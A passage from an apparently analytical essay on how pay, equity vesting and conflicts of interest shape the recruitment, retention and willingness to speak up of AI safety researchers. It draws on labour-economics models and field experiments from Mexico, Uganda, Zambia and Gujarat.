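| Safety pay | Ordinary researchers willing | Top researchers willing | Average mission value of the willing |
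|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50 | 0 | $750,000 |
| $700,000 | 70 | 20 | $706,000 |
| $900,000 | 90 | 40 | $627,000 |

Raising safety pay attracts more and better applicants, but the average applicant cares less about the mission. Motivated people still apply, because anyone willing to take the job at $500,000 is also willing at $900,000. The danger is that the laboratory will hire someone else instead of them.

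Suppose the team has 45 places. If the laboratory picks at random among the willing, its average recruit becomes less motivated as pay rises, as the table shows. If it picks the most skilled, its average recruit becomes more motivated. At $500,000 it hires 45 ordinary researchers, whose average mission value is $750,000. At $900,000 it hires 40 top researchers and 5 ordinary ones, and the average rises to about $772,000. The top researchers give up $600,000 a year to join, so they must care a good deal about the mission. This result assumes that the laboratory can recognize skill and that skilled people care as much as others do.

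Low pay can also be a deliberate filter. Benedict and colleagues describe a theory by Handy and Katz (1998), in which nonprofits offer managers less than the private sector does so that only committed people apply. The nonprofit then saves money on supervision as well as salaries. The filter depends on the pay gap between the two jobs, so it can work even when the lower salary is very high. A laboratory could pay safety researchers $2 million a year and still attract only committed people from among those who could earn $2.5 million in capability research. But it would learn nothing about the motives of a biologist who left a $150,000 university job for the same $2 million.

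So far, mission value has been a reason to join. Schneider and colleagues model a reason to stay away. In their model, a person accepts a job if

pay − cost of effort − (personal aversion × perceived immorality of the job) ≥ value of the alternative.

People with this aversion dislike taking part, whatever the consequences. A person with a strong aversion may refuse to work for a tobacco company even if the job is to make its products less harmful. Schneider and colleagues saw this kind of refusal in a laboratory experiment.

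Some people see the frontier laboratories this way. An objection to a company as a whole applies equally to its safety and capability jobs, so it can affect whether they choose the company over a university but not which of its jobs they prefer. A safety team may therefore lose the applicants who disapprove most of the employer and who might have been most willing to criticize it. Higher pay could persuade some of them to join, but it would first attract people with milder objections.

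### Why the rich may accept a larger discount

An extra $100,000 matters less to someone with $20 million than to someone with debts. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which means that losing a given percentage of one's money hurts equally at any level of wealth. A researcher with this utility and a fixed attachment to the mission would give up the same percentage of their total wealth, including savings, to work on it, however rich they were.

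Suppose that percentage is 20% and capability research pays $4 million over four years. A researcher with no savings would give up $800,000, and so would do safety work for as little as $3.2 million. A researcher with $6 million in savings would have $10 million in total after taking the capability job. They would give up $2 million of that, and so would do safety work for as little as $2 million. A researcher with $16 million in savings would give up the full $4 million and do safety work for nothing.

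If this is right, a stock-market listing could increase the supply of safety researchers. Hundreds or thousands of Anthropic's staff may now be rich enough to ignore a pay gap that would once have determined which job they took. They could move to a safety team, a charity or a government body. However, the calculation only includes money that researchers would keep after moving. Those with unvested equity would lose less money by joining a safety team within the company, where the grant continues, than by working on safety elsewhere.

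Attachment to the mission may not stay fixed either. In *Economic Influences on Moral Values*, Östling (2009) models how changes in income and prices can alter people's moral values, because people adjust their beliefs to fit what they do. Someone who has grown rich from a company's shares might come to think better of its products. More hopefully, higher income might make people more willing to give up money for moral reasons. In an experiment by Schneider and colleagues, people in an immoral but better-paid job were more likely to give up money to reduce harm than people in a moral job were to give up money to do more good. Higher income is one of three explanations they propose, and the evidence for it is only suggestive.

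### Leaving and speaking up

A researcher who disagrees with their employer can leave, or can try to change the organisation through complaint, argument or protest. Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in "Exit, Voice, and Loyalty" (1970). Managers have more reason to listen to people who could leave, but people who can leave easily may not bother to argue. Hirschman worried that those who care most about quality leave first, so the organisation loses their criticism.

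The joining condition shows when this happens. Suppose that 70 ordinary researchers have joined a safety team for $700,000 a year, turning down $1 million for capability research. Their mission values are spread evenly between $300,000 and $1 million. The company then begins to ignore the team's findings, which halves the value of the work to each of them. A charity offers $300,000 a year for safety work that they would value fully.

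The 30 researchers with the lowest mission values now move to capability research, because half their mission value no longer makes up for the $300,000 pay gap. The 20 with the highest mission values leave for the charity, because staying would mean losing purpose they value at more than $400,000. Only 20 researchers remain, all with mission values between those of the two groups that left.

Unvested equity changes who leaves the safety team. If leaving the company also cost each researcher $200,000 a year in lost shares, the 20 who cared most would stay, but the 30 least committed would still transfer to a capability team, because they would keep their shares. The equity keeps the likely critics where they can see the models and argue with the people in charge. Hirschman thought that loyalty could do the same, by holding people in an organisation long enough to make them speak. But equity,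 unlike loyalty, may mean that speaking up costs them money.

### Well-paid jobs as discipline

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, explain why employers might pay more than they need to fill a job. An employer cannot watch its staff all the time, so some will be tempted to slack. It can at most fire those it catches, which is no punishment if they can get the same job elsewhere the next day. By paying more than the going rate, the employer gives its staff something to lose. Other employers do the same, which removes the advantage, but they all hire fewer people at the higher wage. Workers then avoid slacking because being fired means a spell of unemployment.

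The lowest yearly wage that prevents slacking, when there are no unemployment benefits, is

w = e + e(a + b + r)/q.

Here e is the yearly cost of effort to the worker, and a is the rate at which unemployed people find jobs, so a value of 2 for a means an average wait of six months. The rate at which people lose jobs for reasons other than slacking is b, r is the interest rate, and q is the rate at which the employer catches people who slack.

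The same model can describe dissent instead of slacking, with e as the burden on a researcher's conscience of keeping quiet. If e is valued at $50,000 a year, b is 0.1, r is 0.05, and q, the rate at which dissenters are discovered and dismissed, is 0.5, then the lowest salary that keeps the researcher quiet depends on how long a new job takes to find. It is $265,000 if the search takes six months and $1,265,000 if it takes one month. Competition between laboratories therefore raises the pay a dissenter stands to lose, but also makes that pay easier to replace.

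The model fits this case imperfectly. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that workers are identical, so being fired carries no stigma, and they think the mechanism matters most in lower-paid manual jobs. Skilled workers have reputations to protect, which may deter them from shirking even when jobs are plentiful.

Shapiro and Stiglitz's discussion of bonds fits AI researchers better. In principle, workers could deposit money with the employer and lose it if they behave badly. Few workers have enough money, but an employer can get the same effect by holding back part of their pay until later, as vesting does. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that the employer then gains by inventing a reason to fire people just before it has to pay them. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the reason was genuine. A good employer's reputation offers some protection, but applicants often know little about past dismissals.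 A researcher who raises an unwelcome finding a month before a vesting cliff has to trust the employer to take the finding seriously and not use it as an excuse to fire them.

### The expected cost of speaking

The following illustration, with invented figures, puts these ideas together. The expected cost of speaking is

chance of losing the job × (unvested equity + lost future pay).

The chance of dismissal should include only the extra risk that speaking creates, since anyone can lose a job for other reasons. Lost future pay is what the researcher would have earned by staying minus what the next job pays. If speaking adds a 25% chance of dismissal, a researcher who would lose $4 million in unvested equity and $1.6 million in future pay faces an expected cost of 25% × $5.6 million, or $1.4 million.

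The cost falls to about zero if a rival laboratory matches the salary and replaces the equity with a buy-out award. If the rival matches only the salary, the cost is $1 million. For someone who moves to a charity or government job, the cost is still the full $1.4 million.

Whether an expected cost of $1.4 million is enough to silence a researcher depends on what they think speaking would achieve. Suppose the researcher would give up $10 million to stop a dangerous release and thinks a report has a 10% chance of stopping it. Speaking is then worth $1 million to them, less than its expected cost, so they stay silent. If a legal protection or a fair-minded manager cut the chance of dismissal from 25% to 10%, the expected cost would fall to $560,000 and the researcher would speak. They would also speak if the risk of dismissal stayed at 25% but they thought the report had a 20% chance of success.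 A company can therefore hear more bad news without changing anyone's pay by acting on reports and not punishing the people who write them.

The sum leaves out several things, including the loss on the researcher's vested shares if criticism lowers the share price. Former employees also face this loss until they sell. It should discourage public statements more than internal reports, which investors may never hear about.

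The effect on reputation is harder to quantify. A rival may hesitate to hire someone who has publicly criticized an employer, and the researcher would then not receive the buy-out award when they need it. If there is only an even chance that rivals will make their usual offer, the expected cost is $700,000 rather than zero. A regulator or university might think better of a candidate who has spoken up, but neither could replace the equity.

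The employer also has a reputation to protect. Suppose a laboratory fires a safety researcher for an honest report, and the mission value of working there falls by $100,000 a year for each of its 200 remaining safety staff. The laboratory would have to pay them $20 million a year more in total to keep the same people willing to stay. That should discourage managers from such dismissals, provided that the staff find out what happened and believe it. The deterrent is much weaker if the company can plausibly give another reason for the dismissal.

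Any of these losses is easier to bear for a researcher who is already wealthy. Equity gives researchers a reason to stay with their employer until it vests, but once they have sold it, the money makes them more independent.

This makes the effect of a bigger grant hard to determine. Suppose a researcher has $1 million in savings, would lose $1.6 million in future pay if dismissed, and holds a grant of either $8 million or $16 million. The share price stays the same, and the researcher can sell shares as soon as they vest. With logarithmic utility, the loss of utility from dismissal depends on the share of total wealth, including expected pay and unvested equity, that the researcher would lose.

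| Stage | Share at risk, $8 million grant | Share at risk, $16 million grant |
|---|---|---|
| Just joined | 91% | 95% |
| Half vested | 53% | 52% |
| Fully vested | 15% | 9% |

Doubling the grant makes a new recruit slightly more dependent on the employer, makes almost no difference halfway through vesting, and leaves the researcher freer at the end. In theory, higher pay could make safety staff more or less willing to speak, depending on how much of the money they already own and can sell, how likely they are to lose their jobs for speaking, and where they would go next. People may weigh losses more heavily than this utility function allows, which would make the unvested part matter more.

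The employer has some control over when the share at risk is high. A second $8 million grant, made when the first was half vested, would raise it from 53% to 73%. Managers also choose who gets new grants, so a researcher in no danger of dismissal might still keep quiet in the months before that decision. The expected cost of speaking leaves out this incentive because it counts only equity already promised.

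## Experiments on pay, mission and honest reporting

In theory, higher pay could bring a safety team more committed recruits or less committed ones, depending on whom the employer picks and what applicants infer from the offer. Economists have tested parts of this theory by offering real jobs and randomly varying what they told people about the pay or the purpose. Randomizing should make the groups otherwise alike, so a clear difference in their responses must come from the offer. None of the experiments below took place at an AI company. Most of their subjects typed data at home, visited households in villages or measured pollution from factories.

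### How much pay people give up

The most direct way to measure a mission discount is to ask people for the lowest wage they would accept for the same task with and without a purpose. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, did this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. The workers named the lowest payment, between 0 and 30 cents, they would accept for spending a minute interpreting an image. Burbano then drew a payment at random, and only workers whose minimum was no higher than that amount could do the task. Workers had good reason to report their true minimum, because overstating it could lose them the work but could not raise their pay.

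342 workers read about the company's gifts to charity before naming a price, and another 92 named a price without reading about them. The first group asked for 14.0 cents on average, 11% less than the second group's 15.8 cents. But a gap this large would appear by chance more than 5% of the time if the message had no effect.

Workers with perfect ratings from past employers reacted more strongly to the message. Without it, they wanted about 7 cents more than other workers, and with it they gave up about 6 of those cents. If the most skilled people also give up the most for a purpose, a safety team could compete for them without matching the pay for capability research. However, only about 23 of the workers who had not read the message had a perfect rating, which is a small group to base that conclusion on.

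Part of the discount may reflect self-interest rather than morality. Workers who took the charity programme as a sign that the company was trustworthy also tended to ask for less, perhaps because they expected fair treatment. A researcher might accept less from a laboratory with a well-funded safety team for the same reason.

The effect was much larger in Burbano's second experiment. A real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a website for freelancers, and 79 people bid for them. Those who read that the company wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among the others. A few very high bids account for much of this gap, which falls to around $30 after removing them and adjusting for some differences between the bidders. Random assignment also put more Americans in the group without the message (46% against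 26%), and the message promised excellent customer service too, so the company's social purpose may not explain the whole effect.

Applicants lowered their bids even though the start-up had described only its intentions and they had no evidence that it had done anything for the community or the environment. A laboratory's stated mission could likewise reduce the pay applicants ask for before they can check whether the laboratory acts on it, although people who work there for a few years will learn more.

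Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared how purpose and pay attract job applicants. They set up a data-entry company and advertised on the classified-ads website Craigslist in 12 American cities. The 1,103 people who asked for details received a letter offering either $11 or $15 an hour. About half of the letters added that some of the company's clients were charities, such as ones that helped underprivileged children get an education, and that the company charged these charities only what the work cost. The table shows how many people in each group applied.

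| Hourly wage | Letter without the charities | Letter with the charities |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

Raising the wage by 36% increased applications by about 32%, and mentioning the charities increased them by about 24%. Mentioning the charities raised the application rate by roughly eight percentage points at either wage, so higher pay did not weaken the appeal of the charitable purpose.

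Hedblom and colleagues hired 170 of the applicants at random and had them describe street photographs from home for up to ten days. By their estimates, the information about the charities attracted workers who took 15% less time per photograph and were 4% more accurate, though they logged about 20 minutes less work a day. The higher wage attracted workers who were 13% more accurate, and the two together attracted workers who were 21% more accurate.

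The purpose also changed how people worked once hired. On alternate days, everyone saw an on-screen notice that the day's client was a charity. On those days they spent 24% less time on each photograph and 43% less paid time idle, with almost no loss of accuracy. Hedblom and colleagues calculate that a company with more than 411 such workers would recover $1 million a year spent on good causes just from hiring better people. This supports Frank's argument that a company can profit from a reputation for doing good. It also means a laboratory could gain from a safety team's reputation even if it did not act on the team's findings.

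However, a purpose does not reliably make workers honest. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, employed more than 3,000 people and found that 20% more of them shirked their main duty when the employer supported good causes. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. In Burbano and Chiles's experiment, by contrast, an employer's social responsibility substantially reduced lying by workers, about as much as making them sign an honour code. Both experiments concern workers who cheat their employer for their own benefit. A safety researcher who softens a finding deceives other people for the employer's benefit, and loyalty to a mission-driven company could make that easier.

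Schneider and colleagues found, in both administrative data and experiments, that work people see as immoral pays more, and that people who mind acting immorally the least are more likely to take it. This premium is the counterpart of the mission discount. For researchers who think that building more powerful AI is harmful, it may account for some of the extra pay for capability research.

### Whether higher pay attracts less committed people

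Three experiments tested how better terms change who applies for public-spirited jobs. In 2011, Mexico's federal government sought 350 agents to find out what people needed in poor municipalities, many of them troubled by drug violence. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied the recruitment drive, in which 65 sites offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and 41 offered 3,750. In all, 2,254 people took a three-hour exam on reasoning, personality and motivation.

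The higher salary attracted abler people. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored, on average, half a point higher on a 12-question reasoning test. They also scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about motivation for public service, and no differently on integrity. Dal Bó and colleagues explain this by supposing that public-spirited people also tend to be worth more to other employers, so a low salary puts off people with both qualities.

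Applicants' past behavior gives a less consistent picture. At the low-salary sites, 61% had done charity work in the past year, compared with about 51% at the high-salary sites, while rates of volunteering were almost the same. Applicants also have a reason to present themselves as public-spirited, and perhaps a slightly stronger one when the job pays more. The evidence suggests that the higher salary did no serious damage to motivation, but it is weak evidence that the salary improved motivation. The experiment covered only applications and acceptances, so it could not show whether the better-paid recruits did the job better.

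Higher pay had a different effect in Uganda. For *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) worked with BRAC, a large development organisation that was recruiting village health promoters. The women visited households, taught people about health and checked on pregnant women and new mothers. BRAC paid them no salary, but they could earn money by selling products such as soap, salt and cooking oil. Existing promoters earned from 7,000 to 200,000 shillings a month ($2 to $59), averaging about 30,000 ($9).

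BRAC could truthfully advertise any of these figures. Its leaflets gave the highest in some villages, the average in others, and the lowest in others. All the promoters would earn money on the same terms, so only their expectations differed. The highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. It also changed who applied. Deserranno's *Essays in Development* (2020), which describes the same experiment in more detail, reports that the high figure tripled the chance that a woman who had never volunteered in health would apply, but cut the chance by 36% among women who had.

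The difference persisted among the 301 women who got the job. When Deserranno let them donate privately to a health charity, those recruited with the high figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the low one. The high-figure group was also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. The women recruited with the low figure carried out more checks on mothers and received better performance scores.

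To find out why, Deserranno showed the leaflets to 6,845 women elsewhere and asked half of them what they thought of the job. About 47% of those who saw the high figure thought promoters worked mainly to earn money and not to improve health, compared with 40% of those who saw the low one. The women had never heard of the job, so they used the pay to guess what it involved. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, BRAC has since changed its recruitment to stress that the role is voluntary and to play down the earnings.

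In 2010, Zambia's government created a paid job for rural health workers and worried that the prospect of a career would attract people who cared little about their communities. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, tested this by putting up one poster in half of 48 districts and a different one in the other half. The first read, "Want to serve your community?" The second had the words "boost your career" and mentioned the chance of becoming a nurse or clinical officer. Neither poster listed a salary.

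The government was partly right to worry, because the career poster attracted applicants who were, on average, more talented but less public-spirited. Yet the most talented of them were just as public-spirited as the most talented applicants who answered the community poster. People with good alternatives had little reason to apply for a village health job unless they cared about it. The hiring panels mostly chose from this top group, so the career poster gave them better workers who were no less motivated.

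All the recruits trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities, so any later difference in their work should come from the kind of people they were rather than their incentives. Those who had answered the career poster visited 29% more households than the other recruits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by a quarter. Few recruits used the promised career ladder, and by 2019 only 5 of the original 307 health workers across both groups had applied for further professional training.

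### Why the results differ

Deserranno's explanation is that people infer more from pay when a job is unfamiliar. In Mexico, a well-known employer offered a fixed salary for one kind of work, so higher pay did not imply different work. In Uganda, all the money came from selling, so higher pay suggested more selling and less health care. The Zambian job was also new, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. The career poster there advertised promotion to other health jobs, which did not make the work look less worthwhile.

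If this is right, the form of a safety researcher's pay matters as well as its size. The value of a large equity grant depends on how well the company's products do, so an applicant might take the grant as a sign that safety comes second to sales. A higher salary would suggest this less strongly. Researchers with friends at the laboratory can ask them what the safety team does, but a biologist at a university may know as little about the job as the Ugandan women knew about the BRAC job.

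The employers also chose from very different pools of applicants. In Uganda, BRAC chose one woman from two or three applicants in each village. It favoured those who cared about their community, but it could not appoint women the leaflet had already put off. Education and income hardly differed between the Ugandan groups, so higher advertised pay brought no gain in skill to offset the loss of commitment. The Zambian panels had more talented people to choose from and gave talent a lot of weight.

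A laboratory that offers very high pay will have plenty of applicants, which makes its position more like Zambia's. It will find it harder to recognize the right kind of talent, because published research and coding tests show whether a candidate can run experiments but little about how they would handle a result that could delay a launch. The Zambian result gives a laboratory that selects only for technical skill some reason to expect commitment as well, provided its best applicants are giving up better offers to join.

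Disappointment explains some of the Ugandan result too. Women who had seen the figure of 200,000 shillings a month were likely to earn far less, and people who feel misled often leave. When Deserranno compared recruits who were equally public-spirited, the difference in quitting shrank by 40% and was no longer statistically significant. Commitment therefore explains part of the gap, and disappointment could explain much of the rest. People who join a laboratory because of its high valuation could likewise leave if the valuation falls.

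Evidence from other countries is mixed. Deserranno cites work in Denmark by Barfort and colleagues, who found that higher public-sector wages would attract more dishonest and less public-spirited candidates. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues tested several ways of improving public services in Sierra Leone. Changes to recruitment made little difference, while financial incentives and community monitoring had effects. Better pay can improve a workforce without making it more selfish, as in Zambia, but these experiments don't show that it generally will.

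### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even a committed safety researcher depends on an employer with an interest in the results. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied a similar conflict of interest in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing a customer.

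The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Of these, 233 no longer chose their own auditors. The new system assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the pollution measurements, and in the second year auditors could earn more for accurate reports. The other plants kept the old arrangement.

Auditors under the old arrangement reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

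Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in character or training cannot explain the result. This suggests that hiring honest people for AI safety teams may not be enough if the company they report on controls their future income. Safety staff are in some ways more dependent than the Gujarat auditors, who could lose one plant as a client and still work for others. A laboratory's employee has a single employer, which also decides on promotions and new equity grants.

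The experiment cannot show how much changing the source of pay would achieve without the other reforms. An auditor who expects a technician to repeat the measurement has a good reason to be truthful, whoever pays. The fixed fee was also higher than most plants had been paying, so auditors could better afford to do careful work. Repeating a measurement is harder in AI safety, because two competent testers can disagree about whether a model's behaviour is dangerous, and there is often no agreed limit to compare it with. Outside evaluators are the closest equivalent to the auditors, since they are separate organisations that a laboratory may be able to replace.

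The auditors in Gujarat must often have known that their figures were false. "Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias" (2010), by Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, examines a conflict of interest that people may not notice. All participants read the same information about a company for sale. Some played the buyer or seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. The sellers' auditors valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors did.

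Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman then asked for private estimates and paid participants for getting close to the judgment of impartial experts. This gave anyone who had only been pretending to agree with the client a reason to stop. The private estimates still favoured the client, which suggests that the participants believed them. The tester who sincerely reads an ambiguous result as harmless a week before launch is biased in the same way. Protection from dismissal would not help her, because she has no unwelcome conclusion to report.

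The experiment was a role-play with no career at stake, and professionals might be better at resisting this kind of bias. For "Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?" (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were. All the experts worked from the same files, but some believed the prosecution had hired them and others believed the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, enough to change how a court sees an offender. The bias was stronger on the test that left more to the expert's judgment.

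That last result is a reason for safety teams to decide how they will interpret a test before running it. If a team agrees in advance how many successful attacks would make a model too dangerous to release, the results leave less room for interpretation. Interviews with a model, or searches for signs that it is deceiving its developers, are much more open to interpretation.

None of these three experiments tested whether a larger payment produces more bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's participants favoured their clients when very little money was involved, so even modestly paid safety staff may not be impartial. If most of the bias comes simply from being on the company's side, cutting their pay would do little to remove it.

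### How far the results apply to AI researchers

The better-paid Mexican agents earned about $6,000 a year, which Anthropic spends on its average employee in less than two days. The 11% discount on Mechanical Turk and the 55% drop in donations in Uganda are therefore not reliable estimates for someone choosing between two offers of over $1 million. People who can already afford everything they need might give up far more of their pay for a purpose, or they might treat pay as a measure of status and refuse to accept less than their colleagues.

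Some evidence suggests that educated workers accept lower pay for prosocial work. In *Values and Inequality*, Zhang examined online job advertisements in the United States. Among jobs that required a college degree, those advertised with appeals to prosocial values offered lower pay than the others. There was no such difference among jobs that did not require a degree. Most of this evidence comes from comparing advertisements rather than from an experiment, so the jobs could differ in ways the advertisements did not mention. Still, it suggests that people doing small tasks online are not the only ones who accept lower pay for such work.

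The recruitment experiments also changed only the pay or prospects that people expected from a job. None made anyone rich or gave them shares that they would lose by leaving, so the experiments cannot test whether unvested equity keeps researchers quiet or whether money they already own makes them more independent. These experiments are more useful for understanding who applies.

A laboratory could run its own version of the Zambian experiment by sending candidates different descriptions of the same safety job, one emphasizing the equity and the other the team's power to delay a release. It would learn who applies in response to each, but with a few dozen hires a year, it might take a long time to find out which group did better work. It would also need a measure of good safety work as clear as the number of household visits or underweight children in the Zambian experiment.

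Bias in judgment would be easier to study, because an experiment would not have to change anyone's pay. Researchers could show the same ambiguous test results to safety staff from several laboratories, telling some that the model was their employer's and others that it was a rival's. If people found the results less worrying when they thought the model was their employer's, that would be direct evidence of bias. With about 100 participants, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which is much smaller than the largest difference found among the forensic experts. It could also compare staff who have a lot of unvested equity with staff who have little. That comparison would be weaker evidence, because equity would not be randomly assigned, but it would address the effect of extreme pay more directly than any experiment so far.

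## Studies of equity, retention and whistleblowing in other industries

Companies have granted employees shares and options for decades, and economists have used their records to study who accepts lower pay, who leaves when equity vests and who reports fraud. Researchers can't run experiments with grants worth several million dollars, so they rely on pay that wasn't assigned at random. A company that gives its staff a lot of options probably differs in many other ways from one that gives them few, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the equity.

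### Lower pay for work people value

Scott Stern's "Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?" (2004) studies biologists leaving postdoctoral posts, the temporary research jobs that follow a doctorate. Only some of the companies recruiting them let staff publish their research. Comparing salaries across companies would be misleading, because companies that encourage science may also hire better scientists, whom any employer would pay more. Stern instead compared the offers each biologist had received, including those they turned down.

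Stern found that job offers that let scientists publish paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less, but this discount appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person. Comparing different people's salaries can hide it. Suppose a strong biologist turns down $120,000 from a company that forbids publishing and accepts $100,000 from one that allows it, while a weaker biologist accepts $100,000 from a company that forbids it. Their salaries are the same, although the first biologist gave up $20,000 to be able to publish. Offers that allowed more science still paid less when Stern left out university jobs.

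The sample was small and included only people with more than one offer. Publishing also builds a reputation that other employers can see, so some of these biologists may have accepted lower pay at first to earn more later. Even so, they are a good comparison for AI researchers because they were highly trained and choosing between several employers. The same method would work for anyone with offers from both a safety team and a capabilities team.

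Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, used data on the whole Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online how environmentally sustainable 95 sectors seemed, then compared pay in the top fifth of sectors with pay elsewhere. Their main analysis covers men, because Sweden's military had tested most men's reasoning and personality at enlistment. They used the test results to compare equally able men in the same occupation and year, allowing for where the men lived.

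Men in the most sustainable sectors earned about 8% less. The gap was about 13% in occupations found in almost every sector, such as accountancy. In Sweden, teachers earn roughly 30% less than comparable workers and social workers roughly 20% less, so an 8% gap is plausible for jobs that offer a milder sense of purpose.

The pay gap was about 5% among people who moved between the two kinds of sector and nearly 10% among people who never did. Krueger and colleagues suggest that those who stay put have stronger preferences. If so, a committed group gives up much more pay than the average. However, researchers can't check the larger figure by tracking changes in individuals' pay, because the people in this group never switched.

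Shorter hours and faster promotion do not seem to explain the pay gap, because workers in sustainable sectors did not work less and the gap was still there after ten years with the same employer. It is harder to rule out that some dirty industries make more money and share it with their staff. Comparing companies within an industry helps with this. The company with the best environmental rating in its industry paid about 4% less than its peers, though the ratings cover mainly large, listed companies.

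Krueger and colleagues also found that companies paid staff more in years when bad news came out about their environmental, social or governance record. This fits Frank's argument that a good reputation lets a company pay less.

The Swedish data give less support to the idea that rich people will accept a larger discount. Workers in the richest fifth were 2.4 percentage points less likely than those in the poorest fifth to work in a sustainable sector. The difference disappeared when Krueger and colleagues followed the same people over time, so becoming richer did not seem to make them more or less likely to work in one. But the wealth records cover only 2001 to 2007, and few Swedes can have gained as much in those years as Anthropic's early staff did from its listing.

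### Leaving before and after equity vests

Some of the best evidence on whether unvested equity keeps people in their jobs comes from a change in American accounting rules. FAS 123-R, which took effect in 2005 and 2006, required companies to count the value of staff options as an expense. It did not apply to options that had already vested, so many companies cancelled the remaining vesting periods just before the rule took effect for them. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) examined 723 companies that did this. Their chief executives could then leave with 33% more of their options, and the rate at which they left voluntarily rose from 5% to 21%.

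The rule took effect at each company at the start of its financial year, which varies between companies and has little to do with whether the chief executive wants to quit. Some other event is therefore unlikely to have caused all the departures. The main weakness is that companies chose whether to cancel vesting. A board that already expected its chief executive to leave, or did not mind, had less reason not to cancel it. The size of the effect also depends somewhat on the sample. In Jochem and colleagues' 2015 draft, which covered 767 companies, departures rose from 6% to 19%.

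Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) found in *The option to quit* that after companies made large option grants to a broad range of staff, fewer people left for about three years, and then more left than usual. The later increase offset the whole of the earlier decrease, so most of the people whom the options kept had only postponed leaving. At a company that normally loses 100 people a year, this would be like losing 85 in each of three years and 145 in the fourth.

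A company may grant options because it is about to do well, which would keep staff there anyway. Aldatmaz and colleagues therefore looked at unexpected changes in the value of unvested options that staff already held. The results suggest that the options themselves kept people from leaving. The evidence is imperfect because a rising share price also makes a company's future look brighter.

*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) used individual employees' records to see whether they quit just after a vesting date. The quitting rate rose by between 88% and 239% right after vesting, so a normal monthly rate of 1% would rise to between 1.9% and 3.4%. The increase occurred only among people who left by choice, and it was larger for those whose options were worth more. Waiting for options to vest delayed departures by an estimated three to five months.

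AI researchers resemble chief executives in how much money they stand to lose, and ordinary technology staff in how easily they can find another job. Their departures should cluster after the one-year cliff and after a large grant finishes vesting. Monthly vesting should make these clusters less sharp than in Gong and colleagues' data, because another small batch of shares is always about to vest. Buy-out awards should also weaken the clustering among people who move to a rival laboratory.

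A laboratory can test and release a model in a few months, so a safety researcher who waits that long for her shares before resigning in protest may leave after the release she objected to. But she can still argue inside the company during those months. None of these studies recorded what people said while they waited.

### Options at companies that misreported

The closest study on employees staying silent about misconduct is *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016). They identified 663 American companies that faced shareholder lawsuits for misreporting their finances between 1996 and 2011, covering 1,243 company-years of alleged violations. They compared the stock options these companies gave ordinary staff with the grants at other companies in a standard database on executive pay. They also checked which of the accused companies had an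 employee who reported the problem to regulators or the press.

Posner (2016) gives the study's main averages. Each is the number of shares covered by new options for ordinary staff, as a percentage of all the company's shares.

| Companies | Period | Options granted |
|---|---|---|
| Not accused | All years | 1.62% |
| Accused | Before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused | From its start until discovery | 2.49% |
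| Accused | After discovery | 1.67% |
| Accused, with an employee whistleblower | During the misreporting | 1.37% |
| Accused, with no employee whistleblower | During the misreporting | 2.44% |

The last two rows cover a slightly different period from the third, so they do not average to 2.49%. Companies without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than companies with one. Their staff also held more options in total, covering 6.14% of the company's shares, compared with 3.47% at companies with a whistleblower.

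Call and colleagues think that managers may have used options to discourage whistleblowing. Misreporting usually makes a company look more successful than it is, which raises the share price and the value of options. An employee who exposes it lowers the value of their own options and their colleagues'. AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016) quotes Shivaram Rajgopal as saying that even a small increase in stock-based pay can make people less likely to report what they see.

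This argument contains two claims, that managers granted the options to keep staff quiet and that the options did keep them quiet. The evidence for the first is fairly weak. Accused companies were already granting more options than others before the misreporting began, and this earlier difference accounts for more than 60% of the gap during the misreporting. The accused companies' own grants rose by only about 15%.

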